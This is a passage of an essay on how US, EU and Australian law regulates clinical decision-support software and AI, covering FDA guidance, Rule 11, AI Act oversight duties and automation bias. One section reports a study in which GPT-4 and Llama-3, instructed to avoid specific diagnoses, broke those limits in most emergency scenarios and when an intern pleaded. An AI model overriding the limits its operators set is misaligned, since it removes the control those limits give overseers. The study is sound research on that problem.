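According to National Law Review, the FDA denied a formal petition against the 2022 guidance in January 2025. But on 6 January 2026 the agency replaced that guidance with a looser version, without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

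Under the new guidance, software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the support criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This also benefits risk scores, which are among the FDA's examples. For developers, the policy has the same effect as an exemption while it lasts. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion, and they see no clear reason why it didn't just interpret the criterion more broadly.

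Covington notes that the FDA does not say how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The program's own probability estimates could then determine whether the doctor sees any alternatives, although those estimates are part of what she is supposed to check. If the program has no record that the breathless man stopped taking his heart tablets, it may rate lung disease as almost certain and show her nothing else, even though she needs to see an alternative.

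### The FDA's paired examples

The FDA explains the limits of its discretion by describing software it will not regulate, then changing a detail so that it would regulate the product.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
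| Makes the same long-term prediction | Also uses genetic variants of no established relevance | Scientific support |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
| Drafts a report and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | Type of data |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
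| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Urgency and type of data |

A clinician could make the final decision in every row of both columns, so the columns do not differ in her formal authority. The differences in urgency and scientific support do affect whether she could check the output. She has weeks to consider a long-term risk, and she can compare it with what is known about smoking and blood pressure. She has no accepted knowledge for judging a genetic variant that nobody has linked to the disease. The differences in type of data fit this explanation less well, because a radiologist may be better able to check software against an image than against someone else's report of it.

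Gonzalez and Newberger cannot tell how far ahead software must predict a cardiovascular event to escape review. In its examples, the FDA accepts 90 days for the transplant patients but considers 24 hours too short for the heart patients. The FDA also regulates software that uses readings such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital. It calls that use time-critical but gives no number of days.

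### What the developer has to disclose

The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by stating what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should also list the data it needs and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The explanation should let clinicians judge whether the test patients resembled their own, and whether the software performed badly in some groups or was never tested on them. With each recommendation, the software should also show relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data.

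A doctor who read all this would have much of what she needs to apply Bayes' rule, but she would not know how often the tool makes the same mistakes she does.

Two of the FDA's examples are almost the same product, but only one meets the review criterion. The first program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for results in similar patients. It meets the criterion because it supplies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second ranks treatments for depression in the same way, but fails because it provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches. A third program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, also fails, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, because they do not adequately disclose what it takes from the patient's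 record, how independent the test data were from the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

In 2022 the FDA asked for plain-language information on the algorithm's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", which may include the logic. It also wants developers to put the most useful information first to avoid overloading clinicians. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the older requirements were virtually impossible to meet, and they expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome the change.

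Clinicians may benefit too, since few would read forty pages about a model during an appointment. But a general summary can leave out the detail that exposes an error. "A statistical model trained on hospital records" would fairly summarize the pneumonia model described earlier, but would omit that the model treated asthma as protective. The FDA does say that understanding how the software applied its logic to the individual patient helps a clinician.

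Access to sources is also a weaker safeguard than the guidance implies. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the model's wrong one, even though they could read the passage themselves.

### Did the FDA drop the time-critical test?

The FDA's text does not support the conclusion some lawyers drew in January 2026 that urgency no longer counted against a product. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes the FDA as "walking back" both automation and urgency as factors, and so expanding the ways clinicians could use software that is not a device.

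Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed both the support criterion and the review criterion. The revised guidance no longer mentions urgency when it explains the support criterion. But under the review criterion, the FDA still says that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. The same sentence appears in Innolitics' copy of the 2022 text. The FDA moved only its general discussion of automation bias and time pressure to the review criterion. Covington rightly concludes that the overall approach is unchanged.

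The 6 January version of the guidance caused some of the confusion. Gonzalez and Newberger found one remaining reference to urgency under the support criterion, which National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. It evidently was, because the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January without the reference to time-critical decision-making. In the revision history, the FDA describes the deletion as a minor correction to bring the text into line with the 6 January update, so the two versions do not differ in policy.

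The corrected version's list of regulated products still describes several urgent tools as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", which doesn't match the FDA's explanation. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out the same mismatch. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) interprets the FDA as considering urgency under both criteria.

Software that fails any one criterion is a device. Which criterion the rule falls under still matters, because the FDA's enforcement discretion covers only some failures. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours fails the support criterion because it gives a single output, and the FDA could excuse that failure. The program also fails the review criterion, which the FDA's discretion does not cover, so it remains subject to regulation.

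The rule also fits more logically under the review criterion. An urgent alert need not be a directive, and a doctor may be free to ignore it. The FDA's concern is that she has no time to find out whether she should. The agency has never defined how little time makes a decision time-critical, and the extent to which time pressure prevents review is an empirical question.

### Less testing for tools that leave more to the clinician

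A developer whose software meets the four criteria can sell it without submitting it to the FDA. The more a product leaves to the clinician, at least formally, the less outside testing it gets. This makes sense if the clinician's review can replace a regulator's, as it can for some products. For example, when a program warns that two drugs interact and links to the official label, a doctor can check the warning against the label.

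The doctor cannot check a risk score in this way. Suppose a calculator gives 1,000 people a ten-year risk of 12%, but only 70 of them, instead of 120, go on to have a heart attack or stroke. Even if she understands the equation and checks every entry, she will find nothing wrong. If 30 of these people are her patients, she should expect three or four events in ten years and will see about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet if the treatment threshold is 8%, she will offer all 30 a statin that their true average risk of 7% does not justify. Someone would have to follow a large group of patients to discover the error, and the FDA will not require such a study from a developer whose software it has decided not to regulate.

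Supporters of lighter regulation can reply that device rules distort products. A program that can name the most likely diagnosis might instead list it among others to avoid those rules, as Gottlieb feared. Regulation also takes time and money, and a doctor who is denied an untested tool may have to rely on her memory rather than a tested tool. These arguments strongly support exempting reminders and warnings that a doctor can verify in a minute, but they do little to justify leaving risk scores untested, because a doctor cannot tell whether the scores are accurate by reviewing them.

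Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA regulation, agree that the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software. But they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly, and they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety. Sheppard Mullin reports that the day after the FDA loosened its policy, it also withdrew 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

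Outside testing can give a doctor more control as well as protect her patients, because a regulator can require the developer to measure how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is exempt, she has to trust the developer's account of its own tests.

The statute lets the US health secretary classify an exempt software function as a device, after notice and a period for comment, if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone first has to notice the danger, and when a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, the error may look like her own.

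### Europe's Rule 11

The European Union has no equivalent exclusion for software that a clinician can review. Its Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Manufacturers of most class I devices certify their own products. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above, so the boundary between classes I and IIa matters most to many software companies.

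Rule 11 assigns software to these classes. Its current wording, as quoted by the Johner Institute, covers software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". Such software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that merely informs a clinician's decision therefore falls under Rule 11 in Europe, whereas a US developer uses the same description to argue that its product should escape regulation.

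In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework that classifies software by both the possible harm and the software's role. The situation can be critical, serious or non-serious. In each, the software may treat or diagnose, which leads to immediate or near-term action. It may drive clinical management, for example by sorting patients by urgency or guiding the next test. Or it may only inform clinical management, by setting out options or bringing information together. The situation and the role together determine which of four categories the software falls into, from I (lowest) to IV.

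The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025) would rewrite Rule 11 along these lines. The table gives each international category and its class under the proposal.

| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV; class III | III; class IIb | II; class IIa |
| Serious | III; class IIb | II; class IIa | I; class IIa |
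| Non-serious | II; class IIa | I; class I or IIa, depending on the reading | I; class I or IIa, depending on the reading |

Commentators disagree about how much would change. Al-Faruque's *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026) reports that Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said one aim was to keep software out of a higher class when its effect on patients is limited. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and says they largely confirm that almost all medical software belongs at least in class IIa.

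The disagreement comes from a drafting problem. The European Commission makes class I the default, but one exception puts software in class IIa if its output is for a disease or condition "in a non-serious situation". Other exceptions put software for serious and critical situations in class IIa or higher. If every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, a literal reading leaves nothing in class I.

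However, that reading would leave the separate provisions on driving and informing with almost no effect in life-threatening cases. The exception for class III covers outputs for a disease "in a critical situation" with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration, and does not mention the software's role. Taken literally, it would cover a program that only informs clinicians in such a situation, although the exception for class IIa explicitly covers the same program. Under the Regulation's general rules, a device that fits two parts of a rule goes into the stricter class, here class III.

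These provisions make sense only if the opening words of each exception refer to software that itself diagnoses or treats. Software that drives or informs care in a non-serious situation would then stay in class I, as the international framework suggests. This is the better reading and fits the aim Alkhayat described, but it helps only makers of software for minor conditions. Software that informs care in a serious situation would remain in class IIa, even though the international framework puts it in the lowest category. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group already interprets the current rule through the international categories, so the *Solicitors Journal* is right that much of the proposal would confirm current practice.

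Alkhayat admitted that it was hard to "take a matrix and try to turn it into words". The industry association COCIR complains in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are still too open to interpretation, and it has proposed its own wording.

The proposal must pass both the Council, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported on progress on 5 June 2026. Governments then supported the aims but needed more work before they could agree a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's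 public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The current Rule 11 applies until a new one takes effect.

TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position on the reform would mean fewer independent checks, although its members have a commercial interest in such checks. Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One* objects that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would also no longer apply to medical AI by default under the Commission's proposal.

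### Australia's exemption

In 2021 Australia adopted a compromise between the American and European approaches. It exempted decision-support software from entry in the national register of therapeutic goods if it meets three conditions. The software must not directly process or analyse a medical image or a signal from another medical device. Its only purpose must be to provide or support recommendations to health professionals. Its maker must not intend it to replace those professionals' clinical judgment.

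The conditions resemble the first and third US criteria, but none of them requires the developer to let a clinician review the basis for a recommendation. However, exempt software in Australia is still a medical device. It does not need approval before sale, but it must meet the country's basic principles of safety and performance, and its supplier must report serious adverse events. Regulators are therefore more likely to learn about a faulty product than if the law did not treat it as a device.

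### Classifying the three examples

The law treats the stroke flag, the risk calculator and the language model very differently. The European classes in the table follow from the wording of the current and proposed rules.

| Tool | United States | EU, current Rule 11 | EU, proposed Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke flag | Regulated device | Class III | Class IIb if it drives care, class III if it diagnoses |
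| Ten-year risk calculator | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | At least class IIa | Class I or IIa |
| Language model that lists diagnoses from a written case | Not a device if clinicians can review the basis and the use is not urgent | Class IIa to III, depending on the diseases it covers | Class IIa if it only informs care in serious or critical situations |

The stroke flag fails the US test because it analyses CT images and because the decision is urgent. It would still fail without the images, since the FDA also regulates software that uses a radiologist's reported findings and other admission information to indicate whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre. Having radiologists read every scan does not change the product's status. In Europe, its class under the proposal would depend on whether sending a text message about a suspected blockage counts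 as sorting patients or diagnosing them.

A standard risk calculator is close to the FDA's own example of a long-term cardiovascular prediction. Until January 2026, the FDA held that such a score failed the support criterion and was a device. The score is still a device, but the FDA no longer plans to enforce the device rules for it. The FDA does not consider software a device if it lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a patient and lets the doctor review the basis for the list. A list of drugs is a higher level of support than a percentage on Liu and Liu's scale, but the law is stricter about the percentage because it is a single output.

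The language model is the hardest to classify. If a doctor describes a non-urgent case in words and gets back several diagnoses with reasons, the model may meet all four US criteria. If it also interprets an electrocardiogram trace that she uploads, that function is a device even if the text function is not, because the FDA assesses each function separately. A version sold for patients with chest pain in the emergency department would probably not meet the criteria, because those cases are urgent.

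Even for written, non-urgent uses, the main uncertainty is whether a model meets the review criterion. Its output can include reasons and cited studies, but those reasons may not reflect how the model reached the answer, and a doctor cannot inspect its training text as she could a database of trials. Covington notes that the FDA's guidance does not address chatbots for clinicians. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the device rules in both the United States and Europe, even if thousands of doctors use it for diagnosis, because those rules depend on the maker's intended purpose, which may not be medical.

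## What intended-use statements and oversight duties achieve

Once the law treats a product as a medical device, its intended-use statement determines what evidence the maker must supply and what claims the maker may make. The statement restricts clinicians much less. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for other purposes, although a court may consider that use if a patient is harmed. The European Union's AI Act goes further, assigning some duties of human oversight to the maker and others to the hospital.

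### What the maker has to prove

The stroke flag that the FDA permitted in 2018 as ContaCT, now called Viz LVO, is a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool" according to its intended-use statement. The supporting evidence matched that description. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics (2018), the company tested the algorithm on 300 scans, half of them with a blockage, and found a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. For 44 patients whose blockage the software detected, it notified a specialist 7 minutes after the scan on average, compared with 59 minutes under usual care.

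This is good evidence that the software notifies people quickly. The FDA then set rules requiring proof of "effective triage", such as a shorter time to review, and of the algorithm's accuracy for all products of this type. None of the required tests measures whether specialists make the right decision after an alert, or what they do when no alert comes. The company did not have to answer those questions because it had not claimed its product improves diagnosis.

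Narrow claims of this kind help to explain why few makers of AI devices have tested whether their products improve patients' health. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that researchers found three that had, out of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Most makers only have to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so a gap in the evidence for the first product can carry over to later ones.

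The intended-use statement does restrict the maker. A company must notify the FDA again if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, before selling it for the new purpose. The maker of the stroke flag therefore cannot rely on its 2018 evidence to start advertising the flag as a tool for diagnosing strokes.

### "Aid", "adjunct" and "sole basis"

The wording for a sepsis product allows the software more influence. Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 items from a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score and place the patient in one of four risk categories. In its April 2024 order, the FDA (2024) describes the software as an "aid" in assessing whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Products of this type are for "adjunctive use", and clinicians should not treat the result as the "sole basis" for deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

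These phrases forbid very little. An "aid" can influence a decision to any degree, and an "adjunct" only has to be used alongside something else. Hardly any doctor could break the rule against using the score as the sole basis for a decision, because other evidence is always available by the time the score appears. The product is for patients in whom somebody already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

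Suppose a woman comes to the emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse, and her doctor cannot decide whether to start antibiotics. The software puts her in the lowest risk category, so he decides to wait. He has used the score together with his examination and her other results, exactly as the label requires, but the score still determined his decision. If the score was wrong, the label's wording would not have helped him notice.

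The stroke flag's wording is far stricter. Clinicians should not rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis", which, taken literally, means giving the flag no weight at all. But such a flag can raise the probability of a blockage from 30% to more than 70%, and a specialist who has received it cannot go back to thinking 30%. Ignoring it would also defeat the product's purpose, which is to get her to stop other work and open the scan. The sensible reading is that she should use the flag to decide when to look at the images and then decide what to do from the images themselves, although she will look at them expecting to find a clot.

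Other parts of the FDA's sepsis order do more for a doctor's effective control than these phrases do. The maker must publish its test results, including results for groups of patients in whom the software may perform differently, and describe the situations in which it may fall short. It also needs a plan for monitoring the software's performance after sale and telling users about it. A doctor can use that information to decide how much weight to give a score.

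The FDA also lists over-reliance among the risks of sepsis software. To address these risks, it requires, among other measures, a human factors assessment in which the maker shows that the intended users can operate the device safely and interpret its results correctly where they work. However, a nurse can interpret "low risk" correctly without knowing that the software has misclassified the patient.

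Publicity can also undo the careful wording of an intended-use statement. In Clinical Lab Products' *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*, the chief executive of the company behind ImmunoScore says there was previously "no other FDA authorized AI diagnostic for sepsis". Clinicians who learn about the product from the announcement will understand it differently from those who read the label.

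### The letter about stroke software

The stroke flag and its competitors provided the best test of whether intended-use wording reaches clinicians. On 11 April 2022 the FDA wrote to US health care providers because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know what the software was for. The agency reminded them that these products only prioritise scans, cannot rule out a blockage and should not be used for diagnostic decisions. It warned that other uses could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It also advised providers to check which arteries their product covers, since the maker may not have designed or tested it for all of them.

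The FDA did not report how many clinicians had misread an alert or how many patients had been harmed, so the letter is evidence of the problem but not of its size. Most of the letter repeated what ContaCT's intended-use statement had already made plain for four years. The FDA also said it was working with manufacturers to inform their customers, but the letter's recommendations are not binding. When the agency cleared an updated version of ContaCT that October, the intended-use statement still said not to rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis, according to a copy of the clearance on Innolitics.

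On 26 July 2023 the FDA added a new study to the letter and left the recommendations unchanged. The agency had funded the study, but it appeared a year after the letter, so it cannot have prompted it. In that study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence*, Kunst and colleagues (2023) compared the software's results with the original radiology reports for consecutive scans of patients with suspected stroke at two hospitals, each with a different product.

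| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reported by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity in the two largest arteries | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Also counting the next branches of the middle cerebral artery | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Counting all the main arteries of the brain and their first branches | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans for which the software gave no result | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

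The American College of Radiology (2023), some of whose members worked on the study, described sensitivity in the larger arteries as similar to what the makers had reported. That is accurate for hospital B but overstates sensitivity at hospital A. The bigger problem was in the other arteries. When Kunst and colleagues counted blockages in all of them, the software missed about 40% at both hospitals. These figures exclude blockages that the radiologists also missed.

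The maker of the software at hospital B had not specified which arteries its figure covered. A doctor who applied that figure to every blockage would greatly underestimate the chance that a patient with an unflagged scan has one. If 30% of her patients have a blockage, the maker's sensitivity and specificity imply that the probability falls to between 5% and 6% after an unflagged scan. It falls only to about 15% with the 59.4% sensitivity that Kunst and colleagues measured across all the arteries and the 97.9% specificity they measured for the largest ones.

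### How a flag turns into a diagnosis

The alert usually reaches the specialist on a phone, through an app from the same company, and often before a radiologist has read the scan. The American College of Radiology warns that this can cut the radiologist out of checking the result, and that there is "minimal to no warning" on these platforms that the result is for triage only. The danger is greatest where no expert is available to read the scan immediately.

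The specialist can check the scan herself, but the setting makes this difficult. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal explains that finding a blockage can mean following tiny branches through many slices of the scan, which is hard on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. He says neurologists and neurosurgeons know the brain's arteries well but may not examine CT images as closely as the images they take while operating. The app's images are also compressed, so the specialist still has to open the full versions on a workstation. Bansal attributes any over-reliance to teams trying to do the right thing for a patient who is losing brain cells by the minute.

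The absence of an alert misleads people in a different way. In 2018 the FDA reasoned that a blockage missed by the software would do no harm, because the software would send no message and radiologists would find the blockage through the usual process "without interruption". That holds only if the usual process stays as it was before the hospital bought the software. An emergency doctor who is used to alerts arriving within ten minutes of a scan may stop worrying about a clot when twenty minutes pass without an alert, and put off her call to the specialist. Her patient is then worse off than if the hospital didn't have the software. The lack of an alert may not even mean that the software found nothing, since at hospital A it produced no result for one scan in nine.

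Sorting scans by urgency can delay cases the software misses, even if everyone uses it as intended. Bansal may have 40 urgent examinations waiting at once, and he finds it very helpful to know which to read next. But moving flagged scans up the list pushes others down. A patient whose blockage the software missed might drop from fifth in line to ninth and wait longer, even though the scan stays in the queue, as the FDA stresses.

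The letter and the study show that clinicians may not know what a tool is for and that relying on the absence of an alert is dangerous. They don't show how often teams made these mistakes. Better training would help clinicians understand a tool's purpose, but even a doctor who knew the intended-use statement would still receive the alert on her phone, late at night, with no radiologist's report to compare it with.

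### Models with no medical purpose

Clinicians use general-purpose language models for medicine, although the models' developers disclaim any medical purpose. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes growing use of these models for clinical decisions. ECRI, a US non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

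Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a large language model within the limits of non-device decision support. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a support tool that had no FDA authorisation and was used in a doctor's office. They also told the models to support the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and to avoid specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in an emergency.

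The researchers first asked each model a question about preventive care. They then presented it with one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, the user pleaded for help as an intern who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each scenario five times, then repeated the whole test after adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions.

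All the final answers about preventive care followed the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began an answer that broke them and then replaced it with an apology. The table shows how often the models broke the rules in the emergencies.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, with instructions only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with instructions and examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, with instructions only | 80% | 36% |
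| Intern's plea, with instructions and examples | 68% | 76% |

Some of the suggestions seem clinically inappropriate, although Weissman and colleagues judged them all appropriate. Their examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. Many of the other suggestions were what a patient needed, such as adrenaline for the allergic reaction.

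Both models are now several generations old, and current ones may follow such instructions much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a hospital would see today. The researchers also applied the FDA's 2022 guidance, but the emergency results still matter because the 2026 version is no looser about time-critical decisions. A model could also have followed the rules fully without being useful, for example by giving an inexperienced doctor only general information during a cardiac arrest.

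The study shows that a product's legal status depends little on the advice it gives. Software that a company sells for emergencies is a regulated device when it advises "Give adrenaline now", but a general chatbot that gives a doctor the same advice is unregulated. The doctor using the chatbot gets no measured error rate for patients like hers and no list of situations in which it performs badly, and nobody has had to test whether doctors interpret its answers correctly. She is free to reject its advice, but she has less information for judging it than the user of a regulated product.

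Some lawyers think a disclaimer should not be enough to keep a product from being regulated as a medical device. Martin and Peile (2026), writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, as a device because its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. Their argument concerns a product with "Health" in its name, and it is harder to make about a general model that a doctor consults between patients.

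### Europe's oversight duties

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the "provider", usually the company that makes the system, and on the "deployer", such as a hospital that uses it. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under device law. Nearly all decision-support software sold as a device in Europe is now in that group. If the proposed changes to Rule 11 moved a risk calculator into class I, these duties would generally no longer apply to its maker either.

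Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", in the wording quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and monitor how it is working. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions particularly in connection with systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

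Under Article 14, the power to disregard an output is formal authority, while the provisions on limits, interpretation and bias are meant to secure effective control. This makes the article more ambitious than a label that merely calls the software an aid.

Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it, and give them the support they need. For software that flags possible strokes, the company must make clear what the software can miss, and the hospital must make sure the doctor on call at night has learned this.

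General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these duties, again because of their stated purpose. A hospital that gave one a diagnostic purpose could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer would normally have to tell the hospital about the system's known limitations and how it fails. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the developer has no such obligation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Because of that disclaimer, a hospital could take on the provider's responsibilities but lack the information it needs to meet them.

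### When the duties apply

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal on 7 May 2026, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an overview by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It removed machinery from the group of products subject to the full high-risk rules but kept medical devices in that group.

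For medical devices, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original law provided. Even then, many tools will be exempt. If a company puts a stroke-flagging tool on the EU market before that date, the high-risk rules will not apply to the tool until the company significantly changes its design, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. The exemption covers the hospital's duties as well as the maker's. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were on the market earlier, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals.

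The European Union may also reduce makers' duties under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements for those products. It may limit Article 14, which requires makers to build software that people can oversee, but not Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign trained people to oversee it. If the Commission used this power fully, hospitals would keep their duty, while the makers' duty would depend on device law.

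Hospitals that use AI already have a related duty. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations that use AI to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it sensibly. Lawmakers softened this duty in July 2026, so a hospital must now take measures to support its staff's literacy but is explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

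### Can a law require vigilance?

Critics argue that duties like these make people responsible for staying alert without giving them the means to do it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on research into automation in other fields. Limited attention leads people both to follow wrong suggestions and to miss what the machine failed to flag. People also trust an accurate system more, which makes them less likely to notice when it fails.

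This objection applies especially to the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty would be difficult to enforce and that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The company that makes software to flag possible strokes does not control how many scans a radiologist must read in a night. If she has 40 software results to review and a proper check adds two minutes to each, she needs another 80 minutes, and being aware of automation bias does not give her that time.

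Experiments with clinicians support the same conclusion. Qazi and colleagues found that wrong recommendations lowered physicians' scores even after the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models. Few hospitals will offer their staff nearly that much training.

Defenders of the duties can reply that Article 14 governs how a company designs its product, so the company cannot comply just by printing a warning. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary for companies, describes ways a design can fail. The software may present its output as certain, explain it in terms the overseer does not understand, or require her to ask somebody senior before overriding a result. The commentary recommends showing how confident the system is, adding a deliberate extra step before consequential actions, testing explanations on the people who will use them, and making the override easy to access.

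Some evidence supports this reply. The accuracy ratings and traffic-light colours that Qazi and colleagues tested raised the scores of physicians who already had training in AI, so the on-screen information provided a benefit beyond that of the training. Article 26 also partly addresses the complaint about working conditions, since a hospital that gives its overseers no time to check is hardly giving them the support the article requires.

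The reply succeeds for the parts of the law that somebody can inspect. An official can check whether an override button exists, whether the hospital trained the night staff and whether the rota leaves time to open the full images, but not whether a tired doctor remained aware of her own bias. It would be more useful to require a test that mixes wrong outputs into a realistic simulation and counts how many of them clinicians catch at their normal working speed. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's order on sepsis software expressly requires such a test. The EU postponed its duties partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late, so the people writing those standards could still include one.

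## Decisions that cannot wait

A decision is time-critical when checking advice takes long enough for the delay to harm the patient. How much harm a delay does varies widely by condition. By common estimates, a person whose heart has stopped loses about a tenth of their chance of survival with each minute without resuscitation. For a blocked brain artery, Saver and colleagues pooled five trials in *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* (2016) and estimated that among 1,000 patients whose artery was reopened, 39 would end up less disabled if treatment came 15 minutes sooner, or 2.6 patients per minute. Sepsis usually allows more time. Seymour and colleagues (2017) found that in New York State hospitals, the odds of death were about 4% higher for each hour's delay in giving antibiotics.

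The time a check takes varies too. If software suggests that an emergency caller is describing a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher can ask whether the person is breathing normally and get an answer in seconds. A specialist needs a few minutes to open a brain scan and follow the arteries. A doctor checking a sepsis warning may have to examine the patient again, read the notes and wait for a blood result.

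A doctor can therefore keep effective control in an emergency if she can check the AI's output quickly enough. She can also lose control of a decision that could have waited an hour if she has fifteen other patients and no time to check.

### The argument from lack of time

The FDA (2026) does not exempt time-critical software from device regulation. It holds that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review such software's advice, and that this lack of time increases automation bias in urgent situations. The lack of time would justify the rule even if it did not increase bias, because a doctor who distrusts every alert but has no time to look into any of them is still not reviewing them independently.

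The FDA cites one source for automation bias, a six-page conference paper by M. L. Cummings, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Cummings argues that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. This is a plausible account of human attention, but she writes about aviation and military command, so it is not evidence about doctors.

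The law firm Cooley calls the FDA's position controversial, objecting that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice and that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones. The objection to the paper's age is fair. The objection about physicians is weaker, because a physician who can decide quickly can't necessarily review software quickly. An emergency doctor who treats a severe allergic reaction within a minute is acting on signs she has seen many times. She could not find out in that minute whether a sepsis program had counted a high white cell count as a sign of infection when the patient's steroid tablets had caused it.

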